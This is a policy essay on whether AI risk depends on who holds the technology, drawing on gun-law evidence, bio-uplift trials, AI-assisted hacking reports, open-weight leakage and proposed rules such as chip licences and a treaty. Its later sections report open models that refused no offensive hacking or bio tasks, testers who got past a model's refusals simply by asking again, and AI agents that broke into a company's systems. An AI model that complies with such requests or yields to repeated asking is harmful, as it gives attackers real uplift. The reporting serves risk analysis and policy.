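As with Bostrom's homemade nuclear bomb, the number of holders matters for an AI that can help with mass killing. If each of N holders independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

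1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. This is the same figure as for the bomb, but here the risk recurs every year, so it reaches about 95% over three years.

An average of one in a million can hide large differences between people. Suppose that 999,900 users would never do such a thing, and that the other 100 each have a 1% chance of doing it in a year. The chance that at least one of them does it that year is still 63%. The argument for screening is most attractive in this case, because a system that kept out the right 100 people would remove the danger without burdening anyone else. But to bring the risk down to 1% a year, it would have to catch 99 of the 100. If it caught only half, the risk would still be about 39%.

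Screening for bad motives would also miss people who do harm because they are mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for the world, and each independently estimates, with some error, whether the action would help. If the action is harmful, most members may see this and hold back, but one who is too optimistic can still take it. This becomes more likely as the number of people able to act increases.

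Ten well-meaning holders who each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one produce a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. That is the same arithmetic as ten careful companies each building a superintelligence, except that here the error is in deciding to act at all. It is also a higher chance than the 30% assumed earlier for a single malevolent holder:

| Holders | Chance for each | Chance that at least one causes harm |
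|---|---|---|
| One malevolent holder | 30% | 30% |
| Ten well-meaning holders | 5% | 40% |
| A million ordinary users | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% |

The number of people able to act can therefore matter as much as their motives. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each person has roughly a one-in-six chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be worth doing. With four such people, someone is about as likely as not to do it. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

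The 40% figure depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance would fall to 5%. Competition pushes the chance up, since a company that expects a rival to act may see less reason to hold back.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could compare their reasoning with the others', or consider what it would imply if everyone else had examined the question and decided not to act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support this advice. Caution can also do harm when a single party can block a good action. If a treaty needs ten governments to sign and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking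 it harmful, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks a good treaty.

### Amateurs, insiders and governments

A million amateurs are a threat only if some of them can carry out an attack. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the greater biological danger comes from many people with few resources or a few people with great power. The paper's full title lists biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments.

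*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a series of independent steps that an attacker must complete, and more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one. In the model, there are a great many weak actors and a handful of very strong ones. The paper concludes that if an attack did happen, the attacker would probably be highly powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main obstacle.

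An attacker who has a chance s of completing each of n steps has a chance sⁿ of completing them all, which shrinks very quickly as n grows if s is small. A simplified example with invented numbers has 10,000 amateurs with a 20% chance at each step, 100 trained insiders with a 60% chance and five governments with a 95% chance, and assumes that all of them try.

| Expected number who succeed | 10 steps | 5 steps | 3 steps |
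|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0.001 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Trained insiders | 0.6 | 7.8 | 22 |
| Governments | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With ten steps, governments are the main danger and amateurs hardly matter, but with three, amateurs account for about three-quarters of the successes. AI could have a similar effect by removing steps or making each one easier. If it doubled an amateur's chance of completing each of ten steps, from 20% to 40%, the number of amateurs expected to succeed would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1. But AI would have to help with every step. If only one amateur in 100,000 could manage a particular step, the 10,000 amateurs would still almost certainly fail, however much help they had with the rest.

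The table does not include motive, and most governments have strong reasons not to start an epidemic that could reach their own people. Amateurs have less to lose, which could rank them higher.

How much harm malevolent people can do also depends on the technology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Some biological information would be hazardous if a rogue state had it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist did. The importance of who holds an AI model may therefore differ between one that helps with hacking and one that helps with biology.

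Experts still disagree about who poses the most biological risk. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the chain model, think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organized groups, according to a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that most of the risk comes from large numbers of people who would cause a catastrophe if they could, and who have so far been held back only by technical difficulty. The two sides mostly disagree about how many of the hard steps AI will make easy.

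### Malevolent people who reach power

If governments are the most capable attackers, it matters a great deal who runs them. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and they worry about what such people could do with advanced AI. Nearly everyone has these traits to a small degree, but they use "malevolent" only for the extreme end, such as people who would kill former friends just to consolidate their power. This definition is narrower than the general sense of the word, which might also cover someone who accepts mass harm for the sake of an ideology without enjoying it.

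Althaus and Baumann also argue that such people often do rise to power. If they seek power more eagerly than others, they will be more common among leaders than in the general population. Suppose that 1% of people are malevolent in this sense and that they are ten times as likely as anyone else to become the head of a powerful state or company. About 9% of those leaders would then be malevolent. The chance that a group of ten such leaders included at least one malevolent person would be 62%, compared with about 10% if leaders were drawn at random from the population.

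The tenfold figure is invented, and the historical evidence is skewed because people look harder for cruelty in the biography of a dictator who killed millions than in the biographies of rulers whose countries stayed peaceful. Some of the leaders behind catastrophes also sincerely believed they were doing good. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same traits, points out that people with these traits can have moral convictions and can be hard to recognize.

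A licensing board would face the same difficulty. It could check criminal records, which predicted later charges among California's handgun buyers, but ambitious people who expect a background check have reason to keep their records clean. Howard predicts that people who crave power would seek jobs at licensed AI companies. That is more worrying if those people are also good at hiding what they are like.

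Amodei worries about different people for different harms. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he fears those who are already strong or already close to the most powerful AI. Destruction requires much less strength if it is easier to cause than to prevent, so there he fears small groups and individuals, because there are so many of them. He considers the seizure of power the greater danger. If he is right, keeping AI from individuals does nothing to reduce the greater danger, and could increase it if only a few governments and companies end up with the technology.

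### What happened when novices tried

Researchers have begun to measure how much a tool raises a person's chance of success, which they call uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that model the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other half had only the internet.

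Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is no larger than chance would produce, but the people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

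Participants with AI found it less helpful by the end than they had near the beginning, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

These results are only partly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. They also paid participants for their time, and on average participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions. The disturbed loners in Amodei's argument might not have attended so reliably.

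A second trial tested novices at a computer instead of a laboratory bench, and AI helped them much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. It calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself a little more than tripled. With AI, novices often scored close to human experts or above them. The exception was a set of long written questions about viruses, on which the two groups scored about the same.

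The gap between the two trials fits Bleek's finding that much of what Aum lacked was practical skill. AI is already good at supplying knowledge, but in the summer of 2025 it was much worse at helping beginners apply it in practice, so the hands-on steps in the chain model still held them back. Small gains also didn't visibly multiply from one step to the next. If ten independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would become about 29 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for finishing all three of their core tasks, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out some multiplication.

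In his January essay, Amodei gave a higher figure, from Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements, which suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial is consistent with a doubling, but a tripling looks unlikely for the typical task, at least for beginners. Someone with training might benefit more, because they could recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, the AI of 2025 helped the disgruntled postdoc more than the loner. Amodei also wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. Models have improved a great deal since then.

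### Attacks on computers

Malevolent people are already using AI for hacking, which requires no laboratory. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers use tools designed to help organizations test their own defenses, and that anyone can download some of these tools for free. The tools look for systems that are open to the internet and quickly try weak passwords. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers run the tools on cheap open models or buy access to models from illegal resellers, and they have knocked some services offline and broken into others.

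Japan may have seen a steeper rise. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

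The claim that a tool is equally risky whoever holds it is false for tools that find weak passwords. A company can use one to find and change the weak passwords on its own network, and a criminal can use the same tool to break into that network. The danger comes from the holder's purpose, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people," but the tool also lets a malicious holder attack far more targets than before.

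The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had found no new kinds of weakness, and their attacks had only become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency's figures for the year to August support this. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as fraudulent emails or the misuse of a real account. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and judged 80 of them nationally significant.

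This is good evidence that organizations could stop most current AI-assisted attacks, but not that they will. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, as saying that organizations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap." Attackers who can search the whole internet with little effort will find the organizations that still do this.

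The harm also depends on how many times attackers try. As in the example of a thousand attempted pandemics, a defense that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably fail at least once in a thousand attempts. This applies better to fraudulent emails, where each message is a new chance for somebody to make a mistake, than to the simplest attacks. For example, once an organization replaces its weak passwords, a tool that guesses weak passwords will fail however often it tries.

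The NCSC can also count only attacks that somebody noticed, and skilled attackers are better at staying hidden. It expects states such as China and Russia to remain the greatest threat. The chain model would predict roughly this for the most difficult attacks, with cheap tools letting weaker attackers take over the easy ones. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency also thinks that by 2028 somebody will probably have used AI-powered malware to hold part of Britain's critical infrastructure to ransom.

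The NCSC's advice would help much less against a biological attack. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-assisted hacking, which is also far less likely to kill people. Companies can fix some weaknesses, such as a weak password, in minutes. A disease spreads by itself, and no government could vaccinate a country before a new one had begun to spread. Detection, vaccines and treatment would all have to reach huge numbers of people quickly.

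## Whether laws leave the technology to those who break them

A ban on software that finds weak passwords would take it from companies that use it to protect their networks, but perhaps not from criminals. The slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" expresses the same worry. People who argue this way predict that only law-abiding people will give the technology up. They also assume that those people had been using it to protect everybody else from the lawbreakers.

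### When a ban makes things worse

Suppose there are A responsible holders and B malevolent ones. Over some period, each responsible holder causes an expected harm r, through accidents, loss of control or leakage, and prevents an expected harm d by stopping malevolent holders. Each malevolent holder causes an expected harm m, by any route. If a ban takes the technology from a share x of the responsible holders and a share y of the malevolent ones, total harm changes by

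xA(d − r) − yBm

so the ban makes things worse only if

xA(d − r) > yBm

The left side is the protection the public loses minus the harm that responsible holders would have done. The right side is the harm the ban prevents by disarming malevolent holders.

In an example with invented numbers, there are five responsible holders and one malevolent holder, who would cause 0.2 catastrophes on average (m = 0.2). Each responsible holder prevents 0.03 catastrophes. The ban stops all five responsible holders but has only a one-in-five chance of stopping the malevolent one.

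| Expected catastrophes | Safe lawful holders (r = 0.01) | Risky lawful holders (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ban | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| With the ban | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the ban | +0.06 | −0.39 |

If the lawful holders are safe, the slogan is right and the ban does harm. If each of them carries a 10% risk, the ban does a lot of good, removing 0.35 expected catastrophes even if the malevolent holder ignores it completely. The break-even risk is 2.2% per lawful holder. Even with safe lawful holders, the ban would reduce harm if it had more than a 50% chance of stopping the malevolent one.

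Responsible holders cannot prevent more harm than malevolent ones would have caused, so Ad can be at most Bm. Putting that limit into the inequality shows that a ban can make things worse only if

(x − y)Bm > xAr

A ban that disarmed both groups equally (x = y) could therefore never do so, which makes the slogan an objection only to uneven enforcement.

If the equal-risk claim is true, r equals m, and by the same limit the ban would do harm only if the malevolent holders outnumbered the responsible ones. In the example, which has five responsible holders, there would have to be at least seven malevolent ones. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is equally deadly in anyone's hands can therefore reject the slogan without any theory of how criminals behave.

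If six developers each have a 99% chance of causing extinction, a ban that stops five of them still leaves a 99% chance that everyone dies. Adding up expected catastrophes is misleading here because the total falls from about six to one, even though a single catastrophe would kill everyone. This is why Yudkowsky wants a ban that covers every country.

Not everyone a ban fails to stop is malevolent, either. Someone might keep a forbidden model out of principle and do no harm with it, and a foreign government outside the ban might be careful with the technology. Their risk could be closer to r than to m, and if so, leaving the technology to them would be less disastrous than the slogan implies.

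### What happens when gun laws change

In January, the research organization RAND (2026) finished a ten-year project on gun policy with the fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*. The review covers 18 kinds of law and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. Its best-supported findings concern how people store, carry and use guns, so they do not test an outright ban, but they do test the slogan's premises.

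*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. These laws work by lowering r, since most people who have to lock up their guns own them lawfully.

RAND gives the same rating to evidence that "shall-issue" laws increase homicides and violent crime. These laws require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had already reported that they increase firearm violence. Shall-issue laws are probably the closest thing to a test of whether d is larger than r, because they arm more people who have applied for permission. If lawful carriers prevented more harm than they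 caused, violence should have fallen.

The result doesn't show that permit holders fired the extra shots. Thieves may have stolen more guns, or criminals may have armed themselves because they expected their victims to be armed. Carrying a gun in public is also different from keeping one at home. But the finding makes it harder to treat protection by lawful gun owners as obvious.

Protection is hard to measure, and nobody has a good figure for d. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* notes that 72% of American gun owners in a 2023 survey named protection as a major reason for owning a gun, and that researchers have rarely studied rigorously how gun laws affect people's ability to defend themselves. A storage law could save children's lives and still keep some owners from getting to a gun quickly when they need it.

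### Why laws affect people who ignore them

According to the slogan, laws meant to keep guns from dangerous people should fail, because those people won't obey them. RAND finds moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides. It also finds moderate evidence that fewer people kill their partners where the law bars anyone under a domestic violence restraining order from having a gun. Napoletano reports that the evidence is stronger where the law also makes these people hand over the guns they already own. A prohibition is more effective when somebody enforces it than when it relies on dangerous people to comply voluntarily.

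RAND has also become more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a license to buy a gun, may reduce homicides, though it still rates the evidence as limited.

Gun laws can affect even criminals who ignore them, because many illegal guns start out as legal ones. Duke University describes a survey of people on parole in Maryland after the state tightened its gun law in 2013, in which 41% said it had become harder to get a handgun because prices had risen, they lacked a seller they trusted, or fewer people would buy one for them. More than three decades of records on handguns recovered in Boston show that fewer illegally obtained guns came from a state after it limited buyers to one gun a month.

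Most of the parolees did not report more difficulty, so the Maryland law was far from a complete barrier. *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition*, a chapter from the National Research Council, explains that a partial barrier could still help, because criminals may spend less of their careers armed if guns become expensive, inconvenient or legally risky to get. It also warns that keeping guns from people prohibited from having them is difficult in the United States, because guns are so common and there are so many ways to get them.

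So y can be well above zero even if every criminal ignores the law. How far above is uncertain, partly because Congress has blocked most researchers since 2003 from seeing detailed records that trace guns used in crimes. RAND points out that researchers had previously used these records to learn how criminals got their guns and how guns moved between states with strict and lax laws.

### Whether anyone can hide a data center

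The gun-rights author in Shooting News Weekly concedes that limits on advanced AI might work for a short time. Data centers are so large and use so much electricity that running one secretly would be about as hard as hiding a big illegal gun factory or marijuana farm. She still expects cheap computing to defeat any ban eventually, since a calculator that once took up half a city block is now a phone app.

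Her own proposals include keeping AI away from power plants and dangerous chemicals and limiting the resources an AI program can use. Outlaws would ignore these rules too, so the rules would mainly restrain lawful holders. This suggests that she thinks lawful holders also pose part of the danger.

A reader commented on her article that developers wouldn't need to hide a data center, since cloud companies rent computing power by the second to anyone with a credit card. Renting does make it easier for a developer to avoid notice, but it also puts a lawful company between the developer and the chips. A government can require that company to check its customers and report very large jobs, much as it requires gun dealers to run background checks.

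Cheap computing matters more for running a model than for building one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best AI from a year or less earlier. The largest open-weight models need much more computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The article describes research by the software nonprofit Mozilla, which says that most people who have such a model cannot run it. The best model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top score.

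A ban on building more powerful AI is much easier to enforce than a ban on running models that people have already downloaded. Inspecting large data centers may be enough to enforce the first, but enforcing the second could mean searching homes.

### How fast the technology leaks

For now, most malevolent people don't have to break a law to get a powerful model, because somebody will have published one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a common scale and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

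The figure for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so any single measurement depends on its date. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap between what criminals can download and what the leading companies have is therefore probably longer than three months.

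Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in AI generally. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, AISI, the British testing body, reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with the six to ten it had measured for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model released in February. These tests used different tasks and came before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so part of the difference from Raschka's three months may come from the dates.

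On one difficult test, the gap had nearly closed by August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.2's successor produced complete working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments in April. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so the results call for some caution, but they are broadly in line with what the government bodies found.

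The copies also come without working safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times. Open models can be cheap to use, too. A long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

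A developer can also copy from a closed model without access to that model's weights, by training its own model on the closed model's answers. Researchers call this distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that distillation from Claude was clearly part of how the Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3, but nowhere near the whole explanation.

Outright theft of weights has apparently played little part so far. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights. That fall the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business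 Systems...* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights. Cathedral presented its break-in as research, whereas a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

All this leakage weakens the slogan, which treats x and y as separate. If malevolent people mostly use what lawful companies built or published some months earlier, stopping those companies also limits what malevolent people will have next year. Suppose that three-quarters of the malevolent holder's 0.2 expected catastrophes depend on technology that has yet to leak. A ban on the five safe lawful holders would then prevent 0.15 catastrophes and lose the protection that would have prevented 0.1. The ban would reduce harm overall, whereas it increased harm in the earlier version of the example.

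A ban could do nothing about models already in circulation. AISI stresses that open release is permanent because nobody can withdraw or monitor the copies. An earlier ban would leave less for lawbreakers to keep, but only if it also covered the companies that publish open weights. Most of the best of these companies are now in China.

### Rules that slow the careful first

Lawful holders also differ in how careful they are, and a weak rule may stop only those who were already careful. If three of the five lawful developers are careful (r = 0.01), two are careless (r = 0.1), and each still prevents 0.03 catastrophes, then stopping only the careful three adds 0.06 expected catastrophes, while stopping only the careless two removes 0.14.

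Voluntary pledges are the most likely to leave AI to careless companies, because those companies don't have to make any. A mandatory test should do better, because it would make careless companies start on safety work, much of which careful ones would have done anyway. This assumes that the test measures something important and that regulators apply it to everybody.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a system of this kind for the United States, modeled on how the government regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their weights against theft. In 2023 and 2024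 he thought such a law was premature, because nobody knew exactly what to test for, and companies might have done pointless paperwork while the real risks went unnoticed.

Under his proposal, a regulator would judge the model rather than its maker, and so would not have to decide which companies have good intentions. But a power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the internal model behind most of the trouble was never meant for release. His rules on security and incident reporting might have helped, but they would bind only developers under American law, and a Chinese company could still publish weights that Americans download.

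Some people take this as a reason for American companies to drop their own precautions. Mowshowitz mocks them for reasoning that since the genie is out of the bottle, the only way forward is to release a bigger genie. The inequality partly supports him. If precautions mainly lower r, dropping them because others are careless adds to the total risk. The argument for dropping precautions would be stronger if they kept good tools from people defending their own systems, because that would lower d.

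### Giving defenders a head start

Vetted access is meant to keep both d and y high. A developer gives its strongest hacking model only to approved defenders. In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing such a program for qualifying users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The success rate of OpenAI's models on a set of practice hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. A year later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

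The benefit lasts only until attackers have something as good. AISI calls the time open models take to match closed ones "preparation time" for defenders. As an invented example, suppose that defenders with early access fix 20% of their remaining weaknesses each month. They would have 41% left after four months, 21% after seven and 11% after ten. When AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, the number of weaknesses still open when attackers caught up would have risen by more than half, and perhaps doubled. Organizations that have neglected security for decades may be much slower to fix theirs.

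Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Early access would be as useful as it seems only if software makers delivered fixes almost as soon as they published them.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep strong hacking ability from people who would misuse it. He took a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as support for his view. AISI's tests suggest he was a little early, because the best open model that month matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 gave results closer to what he described.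 But a head start of a few months is still useful to defenders, and losing it would not be a reason to give attackers the next model on the same day as defenders.

Vetted access also relies on the developer to choose well. The developer has to trust each organization it approves and everyone who works there, and the anthrax letters exposed the same weakness in licensed laboratories. Small hospitals and town governments may be too obscure to be approved, even though attackers who search the whole internet will find them.

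### Licenses for chips

Governments can also limit who holds AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Under the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, governments would track who has advanced chips, watch for smuggling, and perhaps require features that reveal a chip's location. These controls target terrorist groups and small pariah states. Large rivals would keep their chips and face the threat of sabotage instead.

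A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The rule closes that route by regulating the data centers' owners, who are easier to find and punish than their customers.

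It might slow leakage considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Since Moonshot publishes the best open-weight model, a delay would give defenders everywhere more time, unless another developer took its place. However, a company has some interest in exaggerating the damage when it hopes a government will relent.

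The license rule is based on the assumption that a customer's nationality is a good guide to danger. This makes sense to someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. But the rule does nothing about careless American developers, and it treats careful and reckless Chinese developers the same. If the main danger is losing control of AI, the rule could help by leaving fewer developers in the race to build it, but it could also persuade China that the United States means to win that race.

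### A treaty without approved builders

MIRI's draft treaty would bar everyone from building a superintelligence and put the specialized chips that large AIs need under international supervision. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wants a conservative limit on AI's abilities, because nobody knows how much further developers can go before something goes badly wrong.

The treaty would restrict supply, as the more successful gun laws do. Yudkowsky observes that the limiting resource in AI, rather than land or companies, is chips, which Nvidia cannot make fast enough to meet demand. In the inequality, the treaty is meant to bring both x and y close to 1, in which case the slogan's objection would no longer apply.

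Each of these rules rests on a different belief about holders:

| Rule | Who may have the technology | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Defenders the developer approves | The developer chooses well, and attackers take months to catch up |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' chip controls | Everyone except terrorists and small pariah states | Threats restrain large states |
| US chip license rule | Chinese companies only with American permission | Nationality predicts danger |
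| Amodei's mandatory tests | Any developer whose model passes | Tests can detect the danger in time |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody, for superintelligence | No builder can keep control, and supervisors can find the chips |

Even the treaty requires trust, because its supervisors would control a large share of the world's computing power and the states enforcing it would have to resist using that power themselves. Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit their spread while hating each other. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 distinguished between holders. It allowed five countries to keep their weapons and called on all the others to go without. This precedent shows that enemies can agree to keep a technology from third parties, which is easier than agreeing to give it up themselves.

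Yudkowsky thinks the other powers should destroy a secret data center even if North Korea built it with stolen chips. He says North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs, and he would accept the risk that it might use them, although he doubts it would.

This answer to the slogan is harder to apply to guns. The people best placed to stop a gunman usually need guns of their own, but a state can stop an unfinished superintelligence without having one, because an ordinary missile can destroy a data center. But this works only while the outlaw is still building and somebody knows where. If the outlaw finished in secret, the rest of the world would have nothing comparable to defend itself with, and anyone who believes that people can control a superintelligence would then wish that a responsible holder had built one first.
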